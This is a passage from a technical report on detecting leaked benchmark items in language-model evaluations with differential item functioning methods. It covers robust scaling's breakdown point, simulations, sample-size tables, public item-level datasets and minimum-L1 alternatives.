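If the variance formula used each item's own Y, a large leak would inflate that item's standard error. Once Y is large, the standard error grows in proportion to it, so the item's distance from θ, measured in standard errors, levels off at a1 divided by the standard error of a1. For a slope of 1 with a standard error of 0.55, that is 1.8, so the item would never exceed the usual limit of 1.96, however large its leak.

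Theorem 2 takes the precision of the item parameters as given, which is slightly optimistic. A bad leak pushes an item's success rate in the exposed group towards 100%, where the item's intercept is hard to estimate, so var(d1) also rises. The item then has little influence on the scale, but it is also harder to flag.

### What a low cutoff costs elsewhere

Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that ordinary estimators of this family have a breakdown point of 1/2 if ψ is bounded and never turns back towards zero. The bisquare's ψ turns back, and its objective ρ is bounded. According to Halpin, Huber found that the breakdown point of such an estimator depends on both the cutoff and the data when distances are measured in median absolute deviations. Huber recommended a cutoff of 6 to keep the breakdown point near 1/2. Halpin calculates from later results by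 Li and Zhang that the ordinary bisquare with a cutoff of 1.96 should break down at less than one third.

A low cutoff can give less protection against outliers, although it was meant to give more, because it lets a solution ignore a large part of the data. A compact group of bad items may then fit better than a looser group of good ones. The objective, R, is roughly the number of items a solution leaves out. With k = 1.96 and normal errors, a clean item lowers R by 0.59 on average at the true θ. A leaked item that coincides exactly with the other leaked items lowers R by 1 at their common value. Leaked items can therefore produce the deeper minimum once there are 0.59 of them for every clean item, which is when they make up 37% of the benchmark.

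This calculation uses the correct standard errors, so it also applies to robust scaling whenever the analyst picks the solution with the lowest R, as the robustDIF package does. Theorem 2's guarantee covers the run that starts from the median, but not the choice between that run and a rival one. The Y values of real leaked items are unlikely to coincide exactly, since they have sampling errors too, and two clusters with the same spread are evenly matched only when they have equally many items. But an evaluator who finds a very tight cluster holding 40% of the items should check the run from the median before accepting that cluster as the clean items.

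### Why one half is the limit

Suppose that half the items have leaked and that each leak adds Δ to the item's Y. If we add Δ to the exposed group's ability and subtract Δ from every item's shift, every predicted answer stays the same when the slopes are 1, for the reason given in the first section. But the leaked items now have no shift, and the clean items have a shift of −Δ.

Whatever share of the items has leaked, the responses can also be explained by treating the leaked items as unchanged and the others as shifted. If 20% have leaked, this alternative has 80% of the items shifted, and an analyst can reject it because it requires so many more exceptions. At exactly 50%, both explanations require the same number of exceptions, and the responses give no reason to prefer either. Halpin argues informally from this that no useful DIF method can have a breakdown point above 1/2 without an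 outside criterion.

The same limit applies to any estimator whose estimate rises by Δ when every value rises by Δ. Let Y be a clean set of values, and raise half of them by Δ. Starting from the clean set Y + Δ and lowering the other half by Δ gives the same corrupted set. The estimates for the two clean sets differ by Δ, so the estimate for the corrupted set must be wrong by at least Δ/2 for one of them. Since Δ can be arbitrarily large, the bias is unbounded.

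Benchmark evaluators may have an outside criterion that Halpin's application lacked for identifying the clean cluster. If only the exposed models could have seen the items, a leak can raise Y but hardly lower it, so the lower of two clusters should be clean, even if it is smaller. That inference fails if the reference models had also seen some items, or if the lower cluster is hard for exposed models for some unrelated reason. It also requires a clean cluster, which a benchmark like MBPP may not have, since every MBPP item has a duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

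### Five and six leaks in the ten-item benchmark

The example shows how suddenly the estimate can fail. Suppose three more items leak, one after another. Item 2's Y rises from 0.45 to 1.98, then item 6's from 0.55 to 2.02, and finally item 4's from 0.50 to 2.00. The standard error stays at 0.2 and the cutoff at 0.37.

| Leaked items | Median | R at the clean cluster | R at the leaked cluster | Result |
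|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.535 | 3.5 | 7.4 | θ = 0.50, flags the three leaked items |
| 4 | 0.575 | 4.5 | 6.4 | θ = 0.51, flags the four leaked items |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5.4 | 5.4 | two equally good solutions, 0.50 and 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 6.4 | 4.4 | θ = 2.00, flags the four clean items |

The fourth leaked item changes the estimate by only 0.01. With the fifth, the median falls between the clusters, more than 0.6 from the nearest item, so every item gets zero weight and the reweighting can't start. Starting from other values leads to an estimate of either 0.50 or 2.00, and R is the same at both.

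With six leaked items, the procedure again runs smoothly but puts the exposed group's advantage at four times its true value. It flags the four clean items as far too hard for the exposed models, with test statistics between −7.4 and −8.4, and passes the six leaked items. An evaluator could not detect the error from the size of those statistics, because they are about as large as the leaked items' statistics were when the method worked. However, the plot of R still has its second dip at 0.50, and an evaluator who expects leaks to make items easier would have reason to prefer that dip.

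### Simulated tests with up to half the items shifted

Proofs about when a method breaks down give little information about how well it performs before that point, so Halpin also simulated tests with increasing numbers of items with DIF, approaching the limit. Each test had 16 items and two groups of 500 respondents, with mean abilities half a standard deviation apart. The number of items with DIF ranged from 0 to 8. For each number, Halpin generated 500 data sets, choosing the affected items at random each time.

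In the simulation, the difficulty of every affected item shifted by 0.5 in the same direction. The slopes ranged from 0.9 to 2.5, so the shift was between 0.45 and 1.25 logits. The advantage estimated for the licensing exam in the first section, 0.895 logits, falls within that range, so the simulation is a fair guide to leaks of that size in human tests.

Halpin compared robust scaling with three other methods. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer among respondents with similar total scores. The likelihood ratio test checks whether a model fits better when an item's parameters are allowed to differ between the groups. Halpin included the lasso, a penalty that shrinks small shifts to zero, as an example of the newer methods.

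With few affected items, robust scaling did about as well as the other methods. Its false positive rate stayed acceptable until 7 of the 16 items had DIF, just short of the theoretical limit of 8, and it kept its power to detect the affected items up to about the same point. The other methods got steadily worse as Halpin added affected items. Among them, Mantel-Haenszel had fewer false positives and more power than the likelihood ratio test. The lasso had as much power as Mantel-Haenszel but as many false positives as the likelihood ratio test.

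The older methods predictably fail earlier because Mantel-Haenszel matches respondents on a total score that includes the affected items, and the likelihood ratio test needs anchors. In the simulation, both used purification, which drops suspicious items from the matching score or anchor set and then repeats the tests. Halpin cites earlier work in which purification failed to control false positives once about a quarter of the items had DIF in the same direction.

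Halpin also ran robust scaling with the true scaling parameter instead of an estimate, to check that the flagging rule itself is sound. The distribution of the estimates shows that, when about half the items are compromised, the flags go wrong because the estimated scale is wrong.

The simulation does not show that every anchor-based method would fail as early, because it did not try other ways of choosing anchors. After the first stage of purification, the anchor set often contained all of the items or none, and in those cases Halpin skipped the purification. The simulated respondents were also independent of one another and followed the 2PL exactly. For a benchmark of 500 items, 7/16 would be about 219 leaked items, but no simulation of this kind has tested that figure with language models.

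### Unbroken but biased

When the share of compromised items is below an estimator's breakdown point, its error is bounded, but the bound can still be too large for the estimate to be useful. Halpin calls results about breakdown "quite weak" for this reason, and Loh describes the breakdown point as a very rough notion. The median, for example, can move far from its uncontaminated value without breaking down.

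Let the clean Y values follow a normal distribution around θ with standard error s, and let a share e of all items have leaked, each by enough to lie above the median. Half of all items lie below the median, and every one of them is clean. Clean items make up only 1 − e of the benchmark, so the median sits at the point with a share 0.5/(1 − e) of the clean items below it. In a benchmark with many items, its bias is therefore

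bias = s × z(1 / (2(1 − e)))

where z(p) is the standard normal quantile, the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. This is the largest bias that leaks in one direction can cause, because moving the leaked items further up does not move the median. The mean has no such ceiling. The table compares the two for s = 0.2 and leaks that add 1.5 to Y, as in the example.

| Share leaked | Bias of the median, in standard errors | Bias of the median | Bias of the mean |
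|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

At 40% the median is still below its breakdown point, but it is off by almost one standard error of an item. The bias then climbs quickly, to 1.3 standard errors at 45% and 2.1 at 49%, and the formula gives an infinite bias at 50%.

Reweighting removes most of this bias if the leaks are large, because the leaked items fall outside the cutoff and the clean items then determine the estimate. Smaller leaks are more of a problem. An item whose shift leaves it inside the cutoff keeps some weight and biases the estimate without being flagged.

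We can calculate how much this matters from the condition that the pulls of the clean and leaked items must cancel. The next table gives the solutions for a benchmark with many items, 30% of them leaked by the same amount, with k = 1.96 and normal errors. Leaks and biases are measured in item standard errors.

| Size of the leak | Bias of the mean | Bias of the median | Bias of robust scaling | Leaked items flagged |
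|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.25 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 22% |

The leaks in the top row are as large as those in the ten-item example, and robust scaling handles them perfectly. The middle row is closer to what Spiesberger and colleagues measured on MBPP, where the copied items gained about 0.6 logits relative to the rest. That is three standard errors, given a slope of 1 and a standard error of 0.2. In this row the method misses about one leaked item in six, and the scale is barely affected.

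In the bottom row, robust scaling is hardly better than the median and misses nearly four fifths of the leaked items. It overestimates the exposed group's ability by a third of a standard error, or 0.07 when s = 0.2, which could change the order of models that are close together. A benchmark can therefore have few flagged items even when 30% of its items have leaked slightly. Testing more models would help because it reduces the standard error. A leak of a given size in logits then spans more standard errors, which corresponds to a higher row in the table, and a bias of a given number of standard errors is smaller in logits.

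### How close leaks come to the worst case

The bias of the mean is the sum of the shifts divided by the number of items. If the share of affected items and the largest possible shift are fixed, the bias is greatest when every affected item shifts by that maximum in the same direction. Halpin calls this *worst-case DIF*. Psychometricians use the broader term unbalanced DIF when the shifts share a direction but may differ in size.

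Leaks come close to the worst case because they nearly always make items easier. A leaked copy with a wrong answer might make an item harder, but that should be rare. If the reference models have seen some items that the exposed models have not, the shifts can also run in opposite directions and partly cancel. Choosing reference models for their lack of exposure removes this source of cancellation.

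The UNICEF data on children in Fiji and Vietnam show the benefit of having item shifts in both directions. The intercept test flagged six of the ten items, although the guarantee covers at most four. Three were easier for the Vietnamese children than the common scale implied (saying ten or more words, saying sentences of five or more words, and counting to ten), with test statistics from 2.6 to 3.6. The other three were harder (recognising five letters, writing one's name, and doing activities without giving up), with statistics from −5.0 to −8.2. The four remaining items had statistics within 0.3 of zero.

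With three outliers on each side, the other four items were in the middle of the distribution, and this balance is partly why Halpin trusted the result. No one knows which items truly work alike in both countries, so Halpin could only judge whether the result was plausible, not test it against the truth. That judgement would be much harder to justify if six of ten items had leaked, because all six would lie on the same side and the median would fall among them.

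Unlike in the worst case, leaks shift items by different amounts. A well-known puzzle may be copied across hundreds of web pages while another item is reworded once, and a hard item leaves more room for improvement than an easy one. Leaked items with different shifts do not cluster around a single wrong value, so the scale can tolerate more of them. Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, proves this for a version of the estimator that targets the difference in mean ability in units of the pooled standard deviation. As the number of test-takers grows, the estimate converges to the most common item value. It therefore needs a majority of clean items to be correct if all affected items share one wrong value, but only two clean items if every affected item has a different shift.

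In a variant of the example, six of the ten items leak by different amounts, with Y values of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0, while the four clean items stay at 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. The clean cluster has an R of 6.4 and no other solution gets below 9.0, so the lowest minimum is the right one even though most of the items have leaked. A run that starts there succeeds. A run that starts at the median, 1.2, stays there because the leaked items on either side pull on it equally. With a tight cluster of identical leaks, the median start succeeded and the start from the lowest point of R failed, so neither start is safe on its own.

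The proof also implies that in large samples each distinct item value produces its own dip in R, whose depth equals the number of items that share that value. Even one leaked item should therefore produce a second dip in the plot, which is a concern only when it is nearly as deep as the first.

Halpin warns that the mechanism starts to work only when the standard errors are substantially smaller than the differences between the items' true values. The cutoff of 1.96 standard errors also shrinks as the standard errors do, so two clean items with independent errors will differ by more than the cutoff about 17% of the time, however many models the evaluator tests. When that happens, the two items don't form a cluster that the method can find. A clean group that outnumbers its largest rival by only an item or two can lose by chance in the same way.

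## Choosing the models to compare, and how many are needed

Robust scaling can only find items that are easier for one group of models than for another, so the choice of groups determines which leaks an audit can find. With fewer models, a leak must be larger before the audit can distinguish it from noise. The examples so far have used a standard error of 0.2 per item, which requires more models than almost any benchmark has.

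### Models from before and after the release

A model that finished training before a benchmark existed can't have seen the finished benchmark. Older models are therefore the obvious reference group, with newer ones as the exposed group, but there are often too few older models.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ran into this problem while measuring how fast AI prices fall at constant capability. Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores of 782 models. The "items" are whole benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and discrimination, and the scaling model predicts the logit of a score instead of a right or wrong answer. Ten benchmarks served as anchors that tied older and newer benchmarks to one scale. Zhu preregistered a DIF test that compared models released before and after each anchor's publication. Seven of the ten anchors were older than nearly every model in the data,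 so the test could not be used on them.

A second registered test grouped the models by calendar year of release and corrected for scores close to the ceiling. It could be applied to nine anchors and flagged six of them. Zhu describes the flags as consistent with contamination but points out that models from different years differ in more than their exposure. Newer models were also trained differently, which may help more on some benchmarks than on others. Passing the test also doesn't show that an anchor is clean, because a leak that helped every year's models equally would produce no difference between the years.

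Refitting the scale without the six flagged anchors hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998) but changed the distances between them. When the ability estimates were treated as exact, the estimated annual price decline fell from 0.89 to 0.38 log units. Under the pre-registered method, which allows for error in the ability estimates, it fell only from 0.51 to 0.34, and the interval for that change included zero.

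The benchmark's release date can also be the wrong place to split the models. For example, a model older than SWE-bench Verified may have trained on the public bug reports and fixes from which the benchmark's tasks were built. For such items, the relevant date is when the question and its answer first appeared online.

Newer models are also usually much stronger. Robust scaling allows for a difference in ability, but the null variance of an item contains the term θ² var(a1), which is 16 times as large at θ = 2 as at θ = 0.5. A wide ability gap between the groups therefore makes leaks harder to detect.

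### One developer against the rest

Comparing one developer's models with everyone else's is better suited to finding gamed questions than leaked ones. One developer may game a benchmark when others don't, but all developers collect training data from the open web, so a question leaked there may affect everyone's models.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They used a Mantel-Haenszel test within three bands of ability, and set the cutoff from the largest statistic in each of 5,000 simulated sets of answers without DIF. The test flagged 13 items.

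HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models on ability within each of these types, 12 of the 13 flags disappeared. The two developers' models may have different strengths across the types, which show up as DIF when models are matched on a single overall score. On a mathematics benchmark, geometry items could be flagged because one developer had concentrated on geometry, even if none of the items had leaked.

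Matching within types has its own drawback. The ability estimates come from the same items being tested, so Stewart and colleagues warn that these estimates can absorb a real difference between developers. If most items of one type had leaked to one developer, matching within that type would hide much of the leak.

The same study compared closed models, whose mean score was 0.776, with open-weight models, whose mean was 0.507. The test flagged no items despite this gap, but with groups this small it would miss many moderate shifts.

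### Models with known exposure

The cleanest comparison would be between models that are known to have seen the items and models that are known not to have. Few models qualify for either group. Open training data can establish exposure, as they did for Olmo 3, but one model does not make a group, and a search that finds no copies is weak evidence of innocence. (Other methods exist for a single suspect model or for unknown exposure.)

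Misclassifying models as exposed or clean makes leaks look smaller. Suppose half the clean models solve an item, and seeing it beforehand gives a model an advantage of 0.895 logits, the size estimated for the licensing exam. If every model in the exposed group has seen the item, 71% solve it. If only half have seen it, about 60% solve it, and the shift is 0.43 logits. If a fifth of the supposedly clean models have seen it too, the difference between the groups falls to 0.26 logits, less than a third of the real advantage.

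A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model and may keep whatever the base model memorised, so an evaluator should not count it as clean just because the fine-tuning data were clean. Many entries on SWE-bench Verified cannot be sorted by exposure because they cannot be traced to a single known model. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs, each of which pairs a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. In 34 runs the developer did not disclose the model, and 23 used several models, which leaves 109 runs of 59 models.

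### Human test-takers

Language models can also be compared with people, who have not trained on the benchmark and are available in larger numbers than models. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared six chatbots with 931 students on a 22-item chemistry test and with more than 4,800 people on a 40-item entrance exam.

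The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items. Logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged 10 items on each test. The chatbots answered one chemistry question correctly every time, compared with 55% of students, and another 24% of the time, compared with 66% of students. Such gaps can arise without leaks, because people and language models find different things difficult. The chemistry test, for instance, included figures and formulas.

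Robust scaling would work poorly for this comparison. Its guarantee requires most items to be clean, and they aren't if 17 of the 22 work differently. That count may be too high, however, because the researchers ran each chatbot 20 times and treated the 120 runs as separate test-takers.

To check for false positives, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people, 50 times for each test, and recorded which items the methods still flagged. An evaluator can usefully run a similar check by splitting the reference models at random and running the audit on the two halves.

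### Shared leaks and even gains

If an item has leaked equally to both groups, both intercepts rise by δ, and

Y = [(d1 + δ) − (d0 + δ)] / a1 = (d1 − d0) / a1

which is its value without the leak. The item just looks easy. This is a practical problem for comparisons among current models, since every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Only a group without that exposure, such as older models or people, could bring such a leak to light.

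Robust scaling also misses a gain spread evenly over all items, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR, because it looks like ability. Treating whole benchmarks as items, as Zhu did, can help, because such a gain still raises the model's MuSR score relative to its scores on other benchmarks. But this doesn't show which questions leaked, and real specialisation in one kind of task produces the same pattern. Ten benchmarks are also very few items for robust scaling, and its guarantee would cover at most four bad ones. If a developer's training raised the scores on all ten equally, the gain would again look like ability.

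### How many test-takers the simulations used

Halpin's breakdown simulation had 500 respondents per group. A second simulation used groups of 200, 350 or 500 to measure how group size affects statistical power, the chance of detecting an item that really has DIF. Each test had 10 items, one of them with DIF. That item had its difficulty shifted by 0.5, its slope doubled, or a milder change in both. Each of the nine combinations of group size and DIF type had 500 simulated data sets. The groups' average abilities differed by up to half a standard deviation in either direction.

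Halpin compared robust scaling with the likelihood ratio test, which does well when only one item has DIF. Both methods had false positive rates reasonably close to 5%, although the likelihood ratio test of both parameters reached 9.4% in one condition. Robust scaling had less power, with a few minor exceptions. The difference was largest when only the slope had changed, and it shrank as the groups grew. Halpin advises against using the slope test with fewer than 350 respondents per group.

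Leaks that flatten an item's curve are therefore the hardest to confirm. But changes in either the slope or the intercept did not affect the test for the other, so an evaluator with few models can still use the intercept test alone.

How far below 200 can the groups go? A rough calculation gives a lower limit on the error. If the models' abilities are known, which is nearly true after hundreds of items, the variance of an item's intercept in a group of n models is

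var(d) ≈ 1 / (n × average of p(1 − p))

where p is each model's chance of a correct answer. For an item with a slope of 1 and a difficulty at the average ability, with normally distributed abilities, the average is 0.207, so var(d) is about 4.8/n. Adding the two groups' variances gives the standard error of Y when the groups have equal ability. A test at the 5% level detects a shift of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time.

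| Models per group | Standard error of Y | Leak detected 80% of the time, in logits | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 21 and 11 | 0.82 | 2.29 | 10 |

The standard error of 0.2 in the earlier examples corresponds to about 240 models per group. Detecting a leak as large as the one in the licensing exam takes about 95 models per group, and detecting one of 0.6 logits, roughly the relative gain from copied MBPP items, takes about 210. With the 21 and 11 models that Stewart and colleagues had, a leak would have to multiply the odds of a correct answer by about ten to be detected.

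Real audits need more models than the table lists, because it assumes independent models and an item of medium difficulty. An item that 93% of models solve needs about three and a half times as many. A steep slope also raises the number needed, by almost half at 2.3, the median slope Bulut found on SWE-bench Verified. A stricter cutoff, to limit false flags across hundreds of items, raises it further.

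### Fitting the model to a few dozen language models

The calculation also assumes that the software can fit the 2PL properly in each group. Human tests usually have many more people than questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have far fewer models than questions. For example, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,871 items using the answers of 12 language models.

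In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how IRT performs in this situation. They took item parameters and distributions of model ability from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated answers under three common IRT models, across 18,000 conditions. Standard software assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, but those of language models can be skewed or form clusters with gaps between them.

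They then compared four ways of fitting the models. Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, averages over an assumed distribution of ability. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many samples from the range of plausible parameter values. Variational inference replaces that range with a simpler approximation that is faster to compute. The fourth method trains a neural network to estimate abilities and item parameters. The researchers checked whether each method could finish, how it performed as benchmarks grew, and whether it gave reliable rankings, predicted scores and item characteristics.

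No method worked well in every case. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the methods that scale to them could give unreliable rankings and item-level results when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well.

This matters more for robust scaling than for a leaderboard, which pools the answers to all items, so errors in single items partly cancel. Robust scaling compares items one by one and needs accurate standard errors as well as accurate parameters. The robustDIF package reads the parameters and standard errors from mirt or lavaan, so users can't easily switch to a faster program when the classical fit fails. Splitting the 59 identifiable models on SWE-bench Verified into two groups would leave about 30 in each, the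 number at which recovery was poor.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, but it shows only that no single model dominates the difficulty estimates, which is a much weaker property than accuracy. The paper fitted IRT to 12 models, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the difficulties from the full and reduced sets had an average correlation of at least 0.97. Even pure noise would produce a high correlation, because all 11 models in each reduced set are also in the full set. If 12 models guessed at random on equally hard items, the items' success rates among all 12 and among 11 of them would still correlate at about 0.96.

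*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that small groups also increase the risk that some items will have no usable estimate. If each of 20 independent models has a 95% chance of solving an item, all 20 will solve it 36% of the time. With 200 models, this would almost never happen. An evaluator should list the items that every exposed model solves and inspect them separately, since they may include the worst leaks.

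Bulut relays Jiang and colleagues' recommendation to simulate answers from one's own fitted model and check whether the software recovers the known parameters. For a leak audit, the simulation should use the real group sizes and include some shifted items. If the procedure can't find those items, an empty list of flags is weak evidence that the benchmark is clean.

### Repeated runs and related models

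Running six models 20 times each gives much less information than running 120 different models once, because a model's later runs mostly repeat its first. If a model can recall an obscure fact, it will probably do so in all 20 runs, and those runs don't show whether other models can recall it.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent respondents in such data:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

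N is the total number of respondents, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a cluster after accounting for ability and item difficulty. With 120 runs in clusters of 20 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of respondents is about 11. If every run of a model gives identical answers, the effective number is 6. Software that treats the 120 runs as independent test-takers will report standard errors that are far too small and flag clean items.

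Simulations can make repeated runs look more useful than they are. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) used a 2PL to recover the rankings of 8 to 12 simulated systems almost perfectly, with 200 to 1,000 trials of each system on each item. But the simulated answers followed the 2PL exactly, so no system had strengths or weaknesses on particular items beyond its general ability. Repeated runs cannot average out such strengths and weaknesses, and Kang's simulation did not test for DIF.

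Repeated runs give a more precise success rate for each model, which helps on items where its answers vary, but the model should still be treated as a single test-taker. Bulut had 62,682 attempts from 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Each run attempted each task more than once, and Bulut modelled the number of successes per run and task instead of treating every attempt as a new test-taker.

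The same formula applies to related models. A hundred models in ten families of ten, with ρ = 0.2, provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Models that share a base model, training data or a developer can get the same items right or wrong for reasons unrelated to a leak. In the connected part of the SWE-bench Verified data, where models and scaffolds overlap, Bulut attributed 81% of the variation in ability to the language model and 14% to the scaffold. Running one model in several scaffolds therefore adds little variety in ability.

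robustDIF can compute standard errors that allow for clusters, but these are unreliable when there are few clusters, and a benchmark may have models from only a dozen developers. They also don't help when the exposed group is a single developer's models, because any habit those models share, whether from a leak or an ordinary training choice, then counts as a difference between the groups. Stewart and colleagues say this dependence may have caused some of their flags.

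### Public item-level data

An audit requires a record of which questions each model got right. Most published scores don't include this, but several public collections do. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a community repository that uses a common format for evaluation results. It includes results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and JudgeBench, which tests models as judges of other models' answers. The SWE-bench team publishes the results of each run task by task.

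| Data | Items | Test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEval | over 160,000 in many data sets | 11 to 252 models per data set |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | over 5,000 from eight benchmarks | 192 models |
| SWE-bench Verified, cleaned by Bulut | 500 | 166 runs |
| HarmBench, used by Stewart and colleagues | 398 | 81 models |
| GPQA Diamond in *Every Eval Ever* | 198 | 69 models |
| JudgeBench in *Every Eval Ever* | 350 | 55 models |

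Even the largest of these, split into two equal groups, would have only 126 models in each, well short of the 200 in Halpin's smallest simulation. Many of the models will also be related to each other. For now, an audit with public data can look for large leaks but has little chance of finding moderate ones.

Public files need checking before use. Bulut compared each SWE-bench run's results with its reported score, where one existed, and found two broken files. One marked every task as unsolved for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%. A file like that in the reference group would make every item look easier for the exposed models than it is.

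### Testing the method with planted leaks

No published study appears to have tested robust scaling on an AI benchmark with leaks that the researchers planted. The closest work is the training experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, who knew exactly which items their models had seen but compared average accuracies instead of running a DIF analysis. The evidence for robust scaling comes from human tests and simulated respondents.

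A direct test would start with a new benchmark, so that no existing model had seen it. Researchers would take many base models from different families and randomly assign each to an exposed or a clean group. Both groups would get the same further training, except that the exposed group's data would also contain some of the benchmark items. The share of items injected should range from zero to beyond the theoretical limit, for example from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points. Running the test separately with exact and reworded copies would show how much worse the method performs when a leak also improves scores on other items.

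For each share of injected items, the researchers would run robust scaling without telling the analyst which items they had injected. They would then count the hits (injected items flagged) and the false flags (clean items flagged). The 0% condition gives the false positive rate without leaks. Another set of new, unrelated questions, kept out of all training, would measure the real difference in ability between the groups, and so the error in the estimated scale.

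Training a clean and an exposed copy of some base models would also help, since comparing the two shows how much easier exposure made each injected item. The two copies of a model should not go into opposite groups of the main analysis, because robust scaling assumes the groups are independent.

The main obstacle is finding enough models. Detecting leaks as large as the licensing exam's would require about 95 independent models per group, and there may not be that many unrelated base models. Researchers could train small models from scratch on different data, but small models may not benefit from a leaked item the way large models do.

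A cheaper test could use existing answers. The researchers would split the models in a public data set into two groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, and then change some wrong answers to right ones in one group. For an item that half the models solve, correcting 42% of the wrong answers raises the success rate to 71%, which imitates a leak of 0.9 logits. Repeating this with many random splits would show how well the method works on real language models, which come in related families and have uneven abilities. Only the training experiment can measure how leaks spread to items that were never copied.

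## Other methods that need no anchors

Robust scaling suits an evaluator who can sort the models into two groups and assume that most items are clean. Several other methods also need no named anchors. Some compare known groups but set the common scale by a different rule. Others work when the evaluator doesn't know which models were exposed, or has only one suspect model.

### The smallest total shift

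In the five-item example of the first section, choosing the set of shifts with the smallest sum of absolute values gave the intended scale. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, developed this rule into a method with p-values. They call it minimum-L1 because L1 is the mathematical name for a sum of absolute values.

As the first section showed, raising the exposed group's ability by c turns each shift δ into δ − a × c without changing any predicted answer. The method chooses the c that minimises

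h(c) = Σ |δ − a × c|

If all slopes are 1, the minimum is at the median of the shifts. When c is below the median, increasing it slightly brings it closer to every shift above it and moves it further from every shift below it, by the same amount. More shifts lie above c than below, so the sum falls. Once c passes the median, more shifts lie below it, so the sum rises.

With unequal slopes, each term equals a × |δ/a − c|, so the solution is a weighted median of the ratios δ/a, with more weight on steeper items. Apart from a constant factor, these ratios are the distances of the Y values from the true gap. With equal slopes, the minimum-L1 solution is therefore the median that robust scaling uses as its starting value.

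The weights matter if leaks affect the steepest items. Suppose six clean items have a slope of 1 and four leaked items have a slope of 2, with the same ratio δ/a for each leak. The leaked items have a total weight of 8 and the clean ones 6, so minimum-L1 picks the wrong scale even though 60% of the items are clean. The plain median of the ratios would still be right. If the steepest slope is ρ times the shallowest, a clean share above ρ/(1 + ρ) guarantees the right scale, which is two thirds for ρ = 2. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that slopes varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark it analysed, which would raise the threshold to 91%. This is a worst case, and a smaller clean share will often be enough.

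To get p-values, the method draws thousands of parameter sets from their estimated sampling distribution and recomputes the scale for each. The spread of an item's shift across the draws therefore includes the uncertainty about the scale.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated tests of 25 items, with 500 or 1,000 test-takers split equally between two groups. They compared it with the lasso (a penalty described below) and with likelihood ratio tests that had 1, 5 or 10 truly clean anchors. The next table gives results for 10 shifted items and intercepts between −1 and 1. Each figure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a method ranks a random shifted item as more suspicious than a random clean one.

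| Method | 500 test-takers, shifts of 0.6–0.7 | 1,000 test-takers, shifts of 0.6–0.7 | 500 test-takers, shifts of 1.2–1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-L1 | 0.933 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Lasso | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.991 |
| Likelihood ratio, 1 anchor | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Likelihood ratio, 5 anchors | 0.917 | 0.975 | 0.991 |
| Likelihood ratio, 10 anchors | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.995 |

Minimum-L1 did better than tests given one or five anchors (items known to be clean), because it uses all 25 items to fix the scale. With ten anchors, the likelihood ratio test matched or slightly beat minimum-L1 in some settings. The researchers also aimed for at most 5% of flagged items to be clean, and minimum-L1 met that target in all 24 settings, with rates between 1.7% and 4.4%.

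These results overstate how well the median would handle leaks, because the simulated shifts went in both directions. In the hardest settings 14 of the 25 items had shifted, eight upwards and six downwards, so the median was still at a clean item. Fourteen leaked items would all have shifted upwards, and the median would have shifted too. Even when fewer than half of the items have leaked, large shifts in one direction bias the median much more than they bias robust scaling.

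Minimum-L1 is better than robust scaling when leaks are few or the shifts roughly balance. For clean items with normal errors and equal slopes, the variance of the median is 1.57 times the minimum, while that of robust scaling at the usual cutoff is a little over twice the minimum. The objective h also has no separate local minima, so the answer doesn't depend on a starting value.

An extension handles several exposed groups at once. With equal slopes, most items must be clean for each group, but the clean items can differ between groups. An evaluator could therefore compare five developers with one reference group even if no item was clean for all five.

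### Penalising the shifts

The lasso fits the same model but adds a charge for every shift. It minimises

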